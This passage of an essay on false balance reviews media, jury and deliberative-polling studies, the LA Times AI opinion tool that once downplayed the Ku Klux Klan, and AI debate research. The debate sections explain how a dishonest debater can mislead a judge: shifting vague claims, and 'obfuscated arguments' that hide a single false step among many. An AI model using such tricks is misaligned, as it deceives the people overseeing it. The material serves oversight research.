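Journalists can report both sides without false balance by giving each space or emphasis in proportion to its support, which researchers call *weight-of-evidence presentation*. Earlier studies found that this works in newspaper articles. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two ways of doing it in a televised discussion, which is closer to a debate between two AI systems. The first was to invite more defenders of the science than deniers, and the second was to explain false balance to viewers beforehand.

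The three experiments involved 887 students at German universities, from Erfurt in the first two and from Erfurt and Aachen in the third. They read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and learned that health authorities recommended a vaccine against it. They then watched a mock discussion in which a vaccine denier demanded impossible standards of safety and hinted at a conspiracy among the authorities. An advocate for the vaccine answered these claims in only some versions. The panel had either three people on each side or five advocates and one denier. The students rated the vaccine and their intention to get it before and after watching.

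In every experiment, the denier worsened people's attitudes to the vaccine and weakened their intentions to have it. In the two larger experiments, the researchers also measured confidence in the vaccine's safety and in the authorities, and both fell. A reply from an advocate reduced the damage.

Outnumbering the denier did not help. In the first experiment, with 101 students, a five-to-one panel seemed to help when an advocate replied and to hurt when nobody did. The second experiment, with nearly four times as many students, did not show this pattern. Schmid and colleagues then suspected that silent supporters make little impression, so they had every guest speak in the third experiment, but this made no reliable difference. Inattention can't explain the failure, because at least 80% of the students in the two larger experiments correctly recalled the number of advocates on the panel, and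 the results were the same among those students.

One possible reason is that the extra speakers added no arguments, since the researchers had divided the same script among them. Another is that a ratio of five to one understates a scientific consensus. If 97% of experts agree, a proportional panel would need about 32 advocates for each denier, too many for a programme to seat. But Schmid and colleagues did not test ratios above five to one, so a more lopsided panel might have worked.

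The warning was more successful. Before the discussion, some students read a notice explaining how giving both sides equal time can mislead, while the others read one about data protection. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage on all three measures. In the third, it protected confidence and intentions but had no significant effect on general attitudes. The third result deserves more trust because the researchers registered their prediction about the warning in advance only for that experiment.

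In the two larger experiments, the advocate's reply accounted for 6% to 15% of the variation in how much students changed, after allowing for the other factors. The warning accounted for 2% to 4% where it worked, and outnumbering always accounted for less than 1%. The warning and the reply worked independently, so a programme can use both.

Schmid and colleagues note that their warning did not say whether the discussion to come was an example of false balance, so the students had to decide for themselves. This makes the warning easy to reuse, but where the evidence really is divided, it might lead viewers to dismiss a minority that has a point. The experiments could not address this problem, because the denier in them was always wrong.

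In the climate experiment, the warning about staged debates brought perceived consensus back to 70%, the same level as among people who had read no article. It also lowered trust in the contrarian scientists but not in the mainstream ones, which suggests that it did not simply make people suspicious of everyone. Cook and colleagues call this kind of warning *inoculation*, because people who have had a misleading technique explained to them may recognize it when they see it again.

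Their second experiment, with 392 people, used a cruder claim: a petition in which more than 31,000 science graduates denied that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign, and the signatories make up only about 0.3% of the Americans who have earned such degrees since 1970. People who read only about the petition put the consensus at 44.5%, compared with 54.5% among people who did not read about it and 51.6% among those who first read about an old cigarette advertisement boasting of 20,679 doctors. These average differences were not statistically significant. The clearer finding was that the petition made strong free-market supporters less accepting of climate science, and that reading about the cigarette advertisement first prevented this. An AI advocate assigned to deny a consensus could find this petition in seconds, and the listener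 would need the opposing system to explain who had signed it.

### The Los Angeles Times and the Ku Klux Klan

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began attaching AI-written opposing views to some of its opinion pieces. The newspaper's owner, the medical entrepreneur Patrick Soon-Shiong, announced the feature, called Insights, in *A letter to readers* (2025). He hoped that a wider range of views would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation". He had earlier blocked the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and told Fox News that hearing only one side creates an echo chamber.

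Clicking the Insights button takes a reader to the foot of the column, where the tool rates the piece on a scale from left to right, summarizes its argument and lists different views on the topic. The AI company Particle helps produce the ratings, and the AI search company Perplexity supplies the system that identifies the column's ideas. No editor checks the text before readers see it. The Los Angeles Times' page for the tool, *Insights*, states that the analysis "makes no judgment on the quality" of the journalism or its viewpoint.

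Within a day, Insights had added "different views" to a column by Gustavo Arellano about the centenary of the removal of Ku Klux Klan members from the city council of Anaheim, California. Arellano presented the removal as a lesson in how to fight white supremacy. Insights wrote that local histories occasionally describe the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". It added that critics thought attention to the Klan distracted from the city's present diversity. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that the newspaper took Insights off that column the next day and left it on the others.

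Some people at the newspaper thought the outcry "inaccurate and overblown", according to an Associated Press story that Click2Houston ran as *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*. They had a point, because the Associated Press quotation stops before the words about minimizing the threat, and those words can be read as a criticism of the local histories. On that reading, the sentence means that some accounts play down what the Klan was, which may well be true. But it appeared under the heading for different views, beneath a column about white supremacy, so readers had good reason to take it as the case for the other side.

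On ordinary political topics, the tool did better. Matt Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican who writes for the newspaper, said its replies to his column were "very fair counterpoints", although it had labelled him centre-left. When a contributor criticized cuts to the federal agency that studies the oceans and the atmosphere, Insights added that supporters of the cuts wanted a smaller government. Readers lose nothing by hearing that view, because it is a real position on a question of values.

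Even there, the format has faults that a debate would not. Walfisz, in *The end of the op-ed*, describes a column by the law professor Joan Williams, who argued that Democrats should learn to connect with working-class voters. Insights objected that giving ground on gay and transgender rights would demoralize the party's base. Williams had already addressed this in the column, writing that advocates had changed their tactics without giving up on full rights. She could have pointed this out in a debate, but here the AI has the last word, as PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* complained. The closest condition that Schmid and colleagues tested is the one in which nobody answers the denier, and it did the most damage.

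Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objects that the political ratings make columns less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative who might have been won over by a column now has to accept that he agrees with something marked "left". If Benton is right, a feature meant to open readers up to other opinions could have the opposite effect. The reports on Insights describe its text and not its readers, so his objection remains a plausible guess.

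Insights was still running in September 2026. It appears beneath Anita Chabria's Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), with a notice that Perplexity powers it and that editorial staff neither create nor edit the text. An opposing view belongs there because there are several defensible answers to how fast AI should be developed. The Klan episode shows the weakness of a tool that looks for another side without anyone deciding whether there is one worth giving.

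### When an AI should give both sides

The BBC trains its reporters to give views "due weight", so that a view's prominence depends on how well the evidence supports it. Grimes accepts that treating opposing opinions as equally worthy is sensible in politics, and objects only to doing so in science. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's guidance on even-handedness make a similar distinction. Under both, a model should fairly describe the main positions on contested political and moral questions, but this doesn't extend to presenting well-established facts as open. A model that followed either would describe both sides of the debate over a cigarette tax and say plainly that cigarettes cause cancer.

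The difficulty with any such rule is deciding which kind of question one faces. In September 2025 the American government announced that it would add a warning to paracetamol, a common painkiller, about a possible link between its use in pregnancy and autism. Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, compare the episode to the MMR scare and accuse the media of false balance again, though they don't measure the coverage. A study of 2.5 million Swedish children found autism in 1.42% of those whose mothers had taken the drug and in 1.33% of the others, a difference of about nine children in 10,000. When the researchers compared brothers and sisters, the difference disappeared, which suggests that something else about the families, such as their genes, explains it. A Japanese study of 200,000 children reached the same conclusion.

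But some of the doubt came from experts. In 2021 a group of 91 scientists had called for precaution, and in 2025 an American society of specialists in pregnancy rejected the government's warning but described the evidence for a causal link as "simply inconclusive".

An AI system could answer a pregnant woman's question about paracetamol by listing some studies that found a link and some that did not. Even if every item were accurate, she would probably conclude that the studies cancel out. The Food and Drug Administration comes close to this in its advisory. It mentions many studies that found an association, says that nobody has established a causal relationship, and adds that there are contrary studies. Ben Saad and colleagues praise the advisory's measured tone, but it doesn't explain why the contrary studies deserve more weight. Flatly denying any link would also mislead her, and she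 might lose trust in the system when she came across the Swedish percentages. A better answer would tell her about the small difference, explain why it disappears when siblings are compared, and add that untreated fever in pregnancy carries its own risks.

Grimes refuses invitations to debate climate deniers and opponents of vaccines. He argues that debating them makes their views look respectable, and that debate favors whoever performs better or lies more readily. His objection also applies to AI debate, where the system defending the false answer may be just as fluent as its opponent. Schmid and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that the harm comes from giving an unscientific view too much weight rather than from letting people hear it, and they found that a good reply removes some of the damage.

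Which of them is right may depend on who is listening. The man who doubts that smoking causes cancer has already heard the case for doubt, so a debate does him little harm and lets him hear the replies. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism may never have heard the case that they do. If the system stages a debate for her by default, it introduces her to that case and then has to undo the effect. A direct answer with the reasons would probably serve her better, with a debate available if she asks. If she does, the system should tell her at the start that it has assigned the two sides and roughly how many experts support each.

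## Opposing expert witnesses and the side that only raises doubt

Courts have relied on paired advocates for centuries, and their rules assume that jurors can learn from hearing experts contradict each other. The US Supreme Court made this assumption explicit in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The ruling told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, but the justices expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage from any that got in. An opposing expert does much the same job as a second AI advocate, so experiments with mock juries can show whether a second advocate helps people tell good evidence from bad.

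### Jurors who doubted both experts

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews about thirty years of research on these safeguards. In her experiments, judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Of the lawyers who read the same materials, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, regardless of its quality. They also planned to question the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. A juror therefore learns almost nothing about a study's quality from the fact that a lawyer attacked it, and has to judge the attack on its merits.

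In an experiment published in 2008, Kovera and Lora Levett tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors do that. Members of the public read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert testified about how easily questioning can sway a witness. Levett and Kovera varied the quality of the research behind this testimony. They also varied the prosecution's reply, giving jurors either no prosecution expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who criticized the defence expert's methods.

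Jurors gave more guilty verdicts whenever a prosecution expert testified, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the defence research was sound. If opposing experts educated jurors, the defence expert should have lost influence mainly when her research was bad. Jurors who read about a missing control group did rate the defence expert as less credible, which hints that they followed the criticism, but the difference was only marginally significant.

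Kovera's explanation is that hearing a second expert made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the research, so they doubted both witnesses. A balanced news story can lower perceived consensus in the same way. Disagreement between two experts is no better evidence of a divided field in court than in the news, because each party picks its own expert and would usually find one however opinion in the field was split.

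Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports three more studies, which used a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. In the murder trial, she tested several ways to improve the procedure, but the results were inconclusive.

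Kovera and a different colleague found an exception in 2015. When the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and explain why they undermined its conclusions, jurors did respond to the quality of the evidence. Cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not a test that gave unreliable scores or measured the wrong thing.

Another experiment seems to contradict Levett and Kovera, but it could not separate understanding from general suspicion. In it, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial that included invalid testimony about hair comparison. A defence expert who explained the limits of that testimony led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But the hair testimony was invalid for everyone, so jurors who doubt any expert whom another expert contradicts would have seemed to understand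 those limits too. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include good evidence as well as bad.

### Rebutting a fingerprint

The same limit applies to a much larger study of expert rebuttal. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial. One version had no fingerprint evidence. In the others, a prosecution expert linked the defendant to a fingerprint, either unopposed or followed by one of three defence experts. The first defence expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, the second had examined this print and found it too poor to compare, and the third had examined it and concluded it could not be the defendant's.

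Before the trial, participants said whether they thought it worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. The percentages below come from CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the American forensic statistics centre that funded the work. The last three columns give the average estimate of how likely the defendant was to have committed the robbery.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict | Estimate: errors equally bad | Estimate: false convictions worse | Estimate: false acquittals worse |
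|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Plus general risk of error | 58% | 68% | 60% | 73% |
| Plus "too poor to compare" | 38% | 54% | 55% | 69% |
| Plus "not the defendant's" | 32% | 53% | 48% | 52% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A defence expert who ruled out the defendant lowered it by 44 points. One who offered no evidence of innocence, and said only that nobody could tell from this print, was nearly as effective, lowering it by 38.

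After these two rebuttals, conviction rates were still 8 and 14 points above those of jurors who had heard no fingerprint evidence, so Mitchell slightly overstated the effect in telling CSAFE that the rebuttals completely neutralized that evidence. The claim is close to true of jurors' estimates of the chance of guilt, except among those who most feared letting a guilty person go. After the "too poor to compare" testimony, that group still put the chance of guilt at 69%, against 47% with no fingerprint evidence.

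The jurors may have reasoned well, since contradictory testimony from two equally trustworthy examiners should roughly cancel out. But the experiment did not vary whether the print really was the defendant's, so it can't show whether the rebuttals brought jurors closer to the truth. The testimony about general error is harder to assess, because how much it should lower confidence depends on how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes.

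### One weak step

The critic's task in these trials was easier than the prosecution's. To defend a claim that rests on a series of steps, an advocate has to defend every step, while a critic needs only one that looks weak. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a listener is 98% sure of each. If the steps are independent, her confidence in the whole argument should be:

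0.98²⁰ = 0.67, or about 67%.

If a critic makes one step look shaky, so that her confidence in it falls from 98% to 70%, her confidence in the whole falls by 19 points, to about 48% (0.98¹⁹ × 0.70). If the defender instead proves one step beyond question, raising it from 98% to 100%, her confidence in the whole rises by only about one point, to 68%.

The 67% depends on the steps being independent. If all 20 rest on the same assumption, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and her confidence could be as high as 98%. If at most one step can be wrong, her confidence should be 60%.

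In a criminal trial, a 67% probability of guilt should usually lead to an acquittal. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She should convict only if guilt is more than ten times as likely as innocence, which means a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. At 67% she should vote not guilty even though she thinks the defendant probably did it. A juror who thinks the two errors are equally bad should convict at anything above 50%, so the two jurors can agree completely about the evidence and still vote differently.

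Mitchell and Garrett's jurors partly distinguished between how likely the defendant was to be guilty and whether to convict him. With no fingerprint evidence, they thought it about as likely as not that he was the robber, but only 24% voted to convict. The distinction was less clear after the "too poor to compare" testimony. Which error a person fears should affect her vote but not how likely she thinks the defendant is to be guilty, yet here it apparently affected her estimate of guilt.

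The burden of proof suits a criminal trial because a court has to decide, and most people would rather it erred toward acquittal. It misleads people on questions of fact. Someone who is 67% sure that a vaccine is safe should say that it probably is. If she reasons like a juror, she may decide that nobody has proved it safe and act as if it were dangerous, although refusing a safe vaccine is also a harmful mistake. Tobacco companies benefited from the same confusion when people treated unproven harm as no harm.

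Many factual claims also rest on several separate lines of evidence, so one weak step does less damage than it would in a chain of reasoning. Suppose five independent lines support a claim, and each has a 60% chance of being enough to establish it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If a critic completely discredits one line, that falls only to 97%. The case against cigarettes is more like this, because studies of smokers and experiments on mice don't depend on each other. But a listener who hasn't been told how the evidence fits together may think that a critic who discredits the mouse experiments has refuted the whole case.

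### Errors that neither side can find

In AI debate, the asymmetry can also favour the liar. The 2018 proposal was based on the hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Barnes and Christiano tested this in *Debate update* (2020) with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

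Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague statements early and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. Under the new rules, the opponent could question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, which made vagueness risky.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses a number too large to factor in practice. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number.

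They also give a method that works for any false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies the claim. Since the claim is false, exactly one of these two statements is false, and nobody knows which. He keeps splitting each statement in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. If she is 99.9% sure of each statement and multiplies the probabilities as though they were independent, she will give the argument a 36% chance of being sound, when the real chance is zero.

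An honest expert may need a long argument, and a dishonest one can hide a mistake in a long argument. In both cases the judge sees many plausible steps, one debater who says they can be trusted, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere. If the critic loses unless he can point to the mistake, a liar can win by making the argument long enough. But a critic who can win just by insisting that a mistake exists can defeat any long argument, including a true one.

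Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more that they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied, with no obvious feature by which a judge could recognize them. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that someone could find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

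### Making the advocate find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way out of this. The critic no longer has to find the mistake. He gives a probability that each step is right, and the advocate has to show that one of his numbers is wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
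2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the question. If this differs from his old number in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
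4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it with higher stakes.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains, and Alice and Bob settle their last points against that judgement.

Suppose Alice has written a program that works, and Bob gives it a 40% chance of working. Alice says this is too low and lists some tests that the program passes. If Bob admits it probably passes them, and his new numbers imply a 90% chance that it works, Alice wins half the points at stake. If he keeps doubting the tests, she picks the test he is most wrong about and continues with that one. Bob can hold out until the last round, but the stakes are highest then, and a person checks the result.

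Suppose the program is broken, and Alice hides this behind ten subclaims. One is false, but she doesn't know which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 points off. If she splits that subclaim the same way, he will be about one point off. She can't find a number that is badly wrong, so she wins almost nothing, and Bob comes out ahead when neither side can find an error.

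### What the protocol assumes

Honest provers do well only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho):

chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim.

They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. For this claim ρ is 4, so a 2% doubt about every study produces at most an 8% doubt about the claim. For a chain of 20 steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, and the same 2% doubt can grow to 40%. Training also takes fewer debates when ρ is small, because the number needed before the scores give a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the claim about the studies and 8,000 for the chain.

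Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she makes, and the person judging the last claim must get it right. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs rises so steeply with the number of subclaims per round that each round can have only a few. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate. In July 2026, a revised version with three additional authors corrected an error in the original main theorem that came from how the paper had defined stability.

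If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, much as a criminal court accepts that some guilty people go free. That is a reasonable choice for training AI systems, but a member of the public who sees Alice lose should not conclude that her answer was false. For mathematics, where one bad step invalidates a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof instead.

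Their results are theorems, and they leave experiments with language models to future work. Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the research. She was impressed by the technical achievement but did not think it should much change people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### When a listener can discount the doubt

In prover–estimator debate, Bob's doubts are claims that can be wrong, and Alice earns points by showing that they are. An advocate in an ordinary debate can try the same thing by asking the critic how likely each step is to be wrong. Suppose the critic gives a 20% chance of error for each of 20 independent steps, and the listener finds no mistakes in the ten she checks. If he were right, that would happen only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so she has reason to think he is exaggerating. If he had claimed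 one error in a thousand steps, she would learn almost nothing from ten checks.

A critic's failure to find a mistake can also be evidence that there isn't one. Return to the listener who is 67% sure of a 20-step argument, or 2 to 1. Suppose the critic has looked for a mistake and found none, and that he would have found a real one 90% of the time. A sound argument always survives such a search and a faulty one survives it one time in ten, so her odds should rise tenfold:

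new odds = 2 × (1 ÷ 0.1) = 20 to 1, or about 95%.

If he would have found a real mistake only 2% of the time, as with the 1,024 statements, she should stay at about 67%.

The reply to doubt works when a critic with the skill and motive to find a flaw has had a fair chance to look. The tobacco companies had decades, a lot of money and every reason to find a fatal flaw in the case against cigarettes, and they never produced one. The reply fails if the critic lacks the data, if the argument is too long for anyone to search, or if the defender can't convince the listener that a flaw would have come to light. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust a method because of long experience, which they can't easily turn into an argument that a layperson could check.

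When an AI only raises doubts, a listener can ask it which step is most likely to be wrong and what evidence would show the error. "There could be an error somewhere" is true of almost everything she believes, so on its own it gives her no reason to be less sure of the disputed claim than of her other beliefs.

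## Balanced briefings and discussion: deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, as in a trial, ordinary people listen to experts who disagree. Unlike jurors, the participants choose the questions and don't have to agree on a verdict. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. By 2021 his team at Stanford University had directed more than 110 of these polls in 32 countries and jurisdictions. In the best-known poll, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them.

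### How a poll works

1. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to take part. Where possible, they also survey a control group that won't attend.
2. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers from opposing sides check it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organizers assign them at random. A moderator tries to cover all the arguments in the briefing and gives no hint of their own view.
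4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of competing experts answers them in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.

Unlike a jury, the groups never vote or try to reach a consensus. According to *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussion, asking people to decide something together may change how the discussion affects them.

### America in One Room

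Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, an event they called "America in One Room". The research organization NORC recruited the voters from a nationally representative panel and surveyed 844 people who did not attend. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend.

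The researchers focused on the 26 proposals that split the parties most sharply. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most of the others with an opinion leaned the same way as their party's extreme members. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count 19 of the changes as statistically significant. The control group's opinions barely moved.

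| Proposal | Republican average, before → after | Democratic average, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 7.90 → 5.32 | 3.30 → 2.44 | 4.60 → 2.88 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.52 → 5.72 | 1.87 → 1.84 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
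| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

In each row, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one party moved further. Democrats already opposed cutting the number of refugees and became more opposed, which counts as attitude polarization. Republicans moved from supporting the cut to leaning against it. Guess and Coppock's experiments found a similar pattern, in which the same information moved supporters and opponents the same way.

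Some of the new information came from other participants, many of whom had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them in the groups. Democrats' support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, and they raised concerns about the cost of such proposals and the national debt. They also heard from people in other parts of the country that a single national minimum wage would ignore local differences.

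Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26 proposals. Part of this is automatic, because someone at 10 can't go any higher and someone at 0 can't go any lower. Democrats who began at 0 on cutting refugee numbers averaged 0.7 afterwards, a rise that these limits may explain. But Republicans who began at 10 averaged 6.5, a fall too large for the limits to explain. The changes among these people also remained on all 26 proposals when the researchers compared them with the control group.

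Feelings toward the other party also changed a great deal. On a feeling thermometer, Democrats rated Republicans 13 points warmer than before, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points warmer. In the social media trials, similar measures moved by one or two points. People who had given the most extreme answers warmed the most. The researchers explain this warming with the *contact hypothesis*, the theory that hostility between groups falls when their members meet as equals and work together on a shared task with institutional support. However, participants filled in the second questionnaire just before they went home, when goodwill was probably highest.

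Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants for a year. The effects on policy opinions were short-lived, according to Stanford CDDRL's summary of the research, *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. The effects on political engagement lasted longer. Participants were more likely than the control group to follow the 2020 election campaign, to believe that their opinions mattered and to know general facts about American politics. Deliberation also affected how they intended to vote. The new opinions of the Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month also faded, so a weekend of discussion may not change policy opinions any more durably.

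### The climate poll and its automated moderator

Flights and hotels limit how many people can deliberate in person. In September 2021 Fishkin's team held an online poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 video groups and a control group of 661. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025) describes the results.

Software moderated the groups. It gave people 45-second turns, prompted those who weren't speaking, intervened when someone was uncivil and took the group through the proposals. It asked the group whether they had covered the arguments on both sides, rather than deciding for them when a topic was finished. Participants rated it at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators, though groups weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. *A1R Climate and Energy*, an account by Helena, the organization behind the event, reports that the discussions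 lasted 12 hours in total and that 91% of participants found the event valuable.

Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from about 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

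The poll also measured how far participants agreed with four statements about climate change. Agreement rose most among people who had begun with the most conservative views on climate policy, while the control group's answers did not change. So two-sided discussion moved the people who had been furthest from the scientific consensus toward it, which is the opposite of a backfire effect. The evidence is limited because the statements were partly about whether climate change is a problem, which mixes fact with concern, and because people who already agreed had little room to move.

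A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked participants which party should control Congress. Among people who said climate was extremely important to their vote, those who had taken part in the poll were about 10% more likely to favour the Democrats than those who had not. Among people who said climate did not matter to their vote, those who had taken part were 23% less likely to favour the Democrats. Taking part seems to have made people's votes reflect their own priorities more closely. Fishkin's team is still studying how long such effects last. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu describes two follow-up surveys of a July 2024 poll of more than 400 young voters.

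### Reading the briefing or talking about it

The organizers argue that a balanced briefing isn't enough by itself. One reason they give is that information alone tends to backfire among partisans, but this claim rests partly on Nyhan and Reifler's study of corrections, which has not held up well.

Stronger support comes from a 2002 poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). They invited people to discuss whether to expand service at the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial developments. J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, that 133 people attended and the researchers paid each of them $200.

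Everyone received a briefing on both questions before the weekend. The researchers then randomly chose which groups would discuss the airport first and which would discuss tax sharing first, and surveyed everyone halfway through, when each group had discussed only one question. People who had discussed tax sharing had changed their opinions on it greatly, while people who had only received the briefing on it had not changed theirs.

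Discussing the airport had only a slight effect. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so most people had probably already heard the arguments about the airport. Across seven other polls, the correlation between how much participants knew beforehand and how far their opinions moved was −0.61, which fits this explanation.

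The New Haven experiment can't show which part of the discussion mattered, because each session included both a small-group conversation and questions to a panel of experts and advocates. People may also have mostly ignored the briefing on a topic until they were about to discuss it.

Discussion can also help people agree on what the choice is about, even if they still prefer different options. Suppose a town can expand its airport, leave it alone or close it. If people rank these options along a single line from more flights to fewer, anyone who puts expansion first will put closure last. Someone who ranks expansion first, closure second and no change last doesn't fit the line. When everyone's ranking fits, preferences are *single-peaked*, and majority votes can't form a cycle in which expansion beats no change, no change beats closure and closure beats expansion. Across thirteen issues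 in deliberative polls, the largest share of people whose rankings fitted the same line rose by an average of ten percentage points.

Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed Europolis, a three-day poll held near Brussels before the 2009 European elections. Compared with a control group, the 348 participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change. Sanders tested five explanations statistically but found none satisfactory: the kind of people who attended, what they learned, the quality of their discussions, pressure to conform, and the influence of the experts and politicians.

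Since everyone at Europolis received the whole package, Sanders had to rely on participants' reports of how much they had read and how useful each part was. This is a weaker test than the one in New Haven, and its failure doesn't rule out any of the five. Participants also became more favourable to the European Union itself, which was not one of the two topics. They had just spent three days meeting people from across Europe at an EU-funded event, so the arguments are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

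*Beyond Polarization* (2026) scores each statement in a group discussion for the position it supports, how well the speaker justified it and whether it adds anything new, then relates the scores to how the group's opinions shifted. This can show which kinds of discussion go with a change of opinion, but researchers would have to vary the discussions themselves to show that they cause it.

### Does discussion make groups more extreme?

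The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean, which he calls the "law of group polarization". He gives two reasons. If most members favour a proposal, most of the arguments they think of will favour it too, so everyone hears an unbalanced set. People also compare themselves with the others and shift to fit in, or keep quiet if they disagree.

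The organizers of deliberative polls reply that their design removes both conditions. Random assignment puts people who disagree in the same group, and the briefing and moderator introduce arguments that nobody present would have thought of. Because people record their final opinions in private, they have less reason to conform to the group.

Random assignment does only part of this work. Suppose the public is evenly split on a proposal, and define a lopsided group of 13 as one with at least ten people on the same side. There are 286 ways to choose ten people from 13, 78 ways to choose eleven, 13 ways to choose twelve and one way to choose all of them, so:

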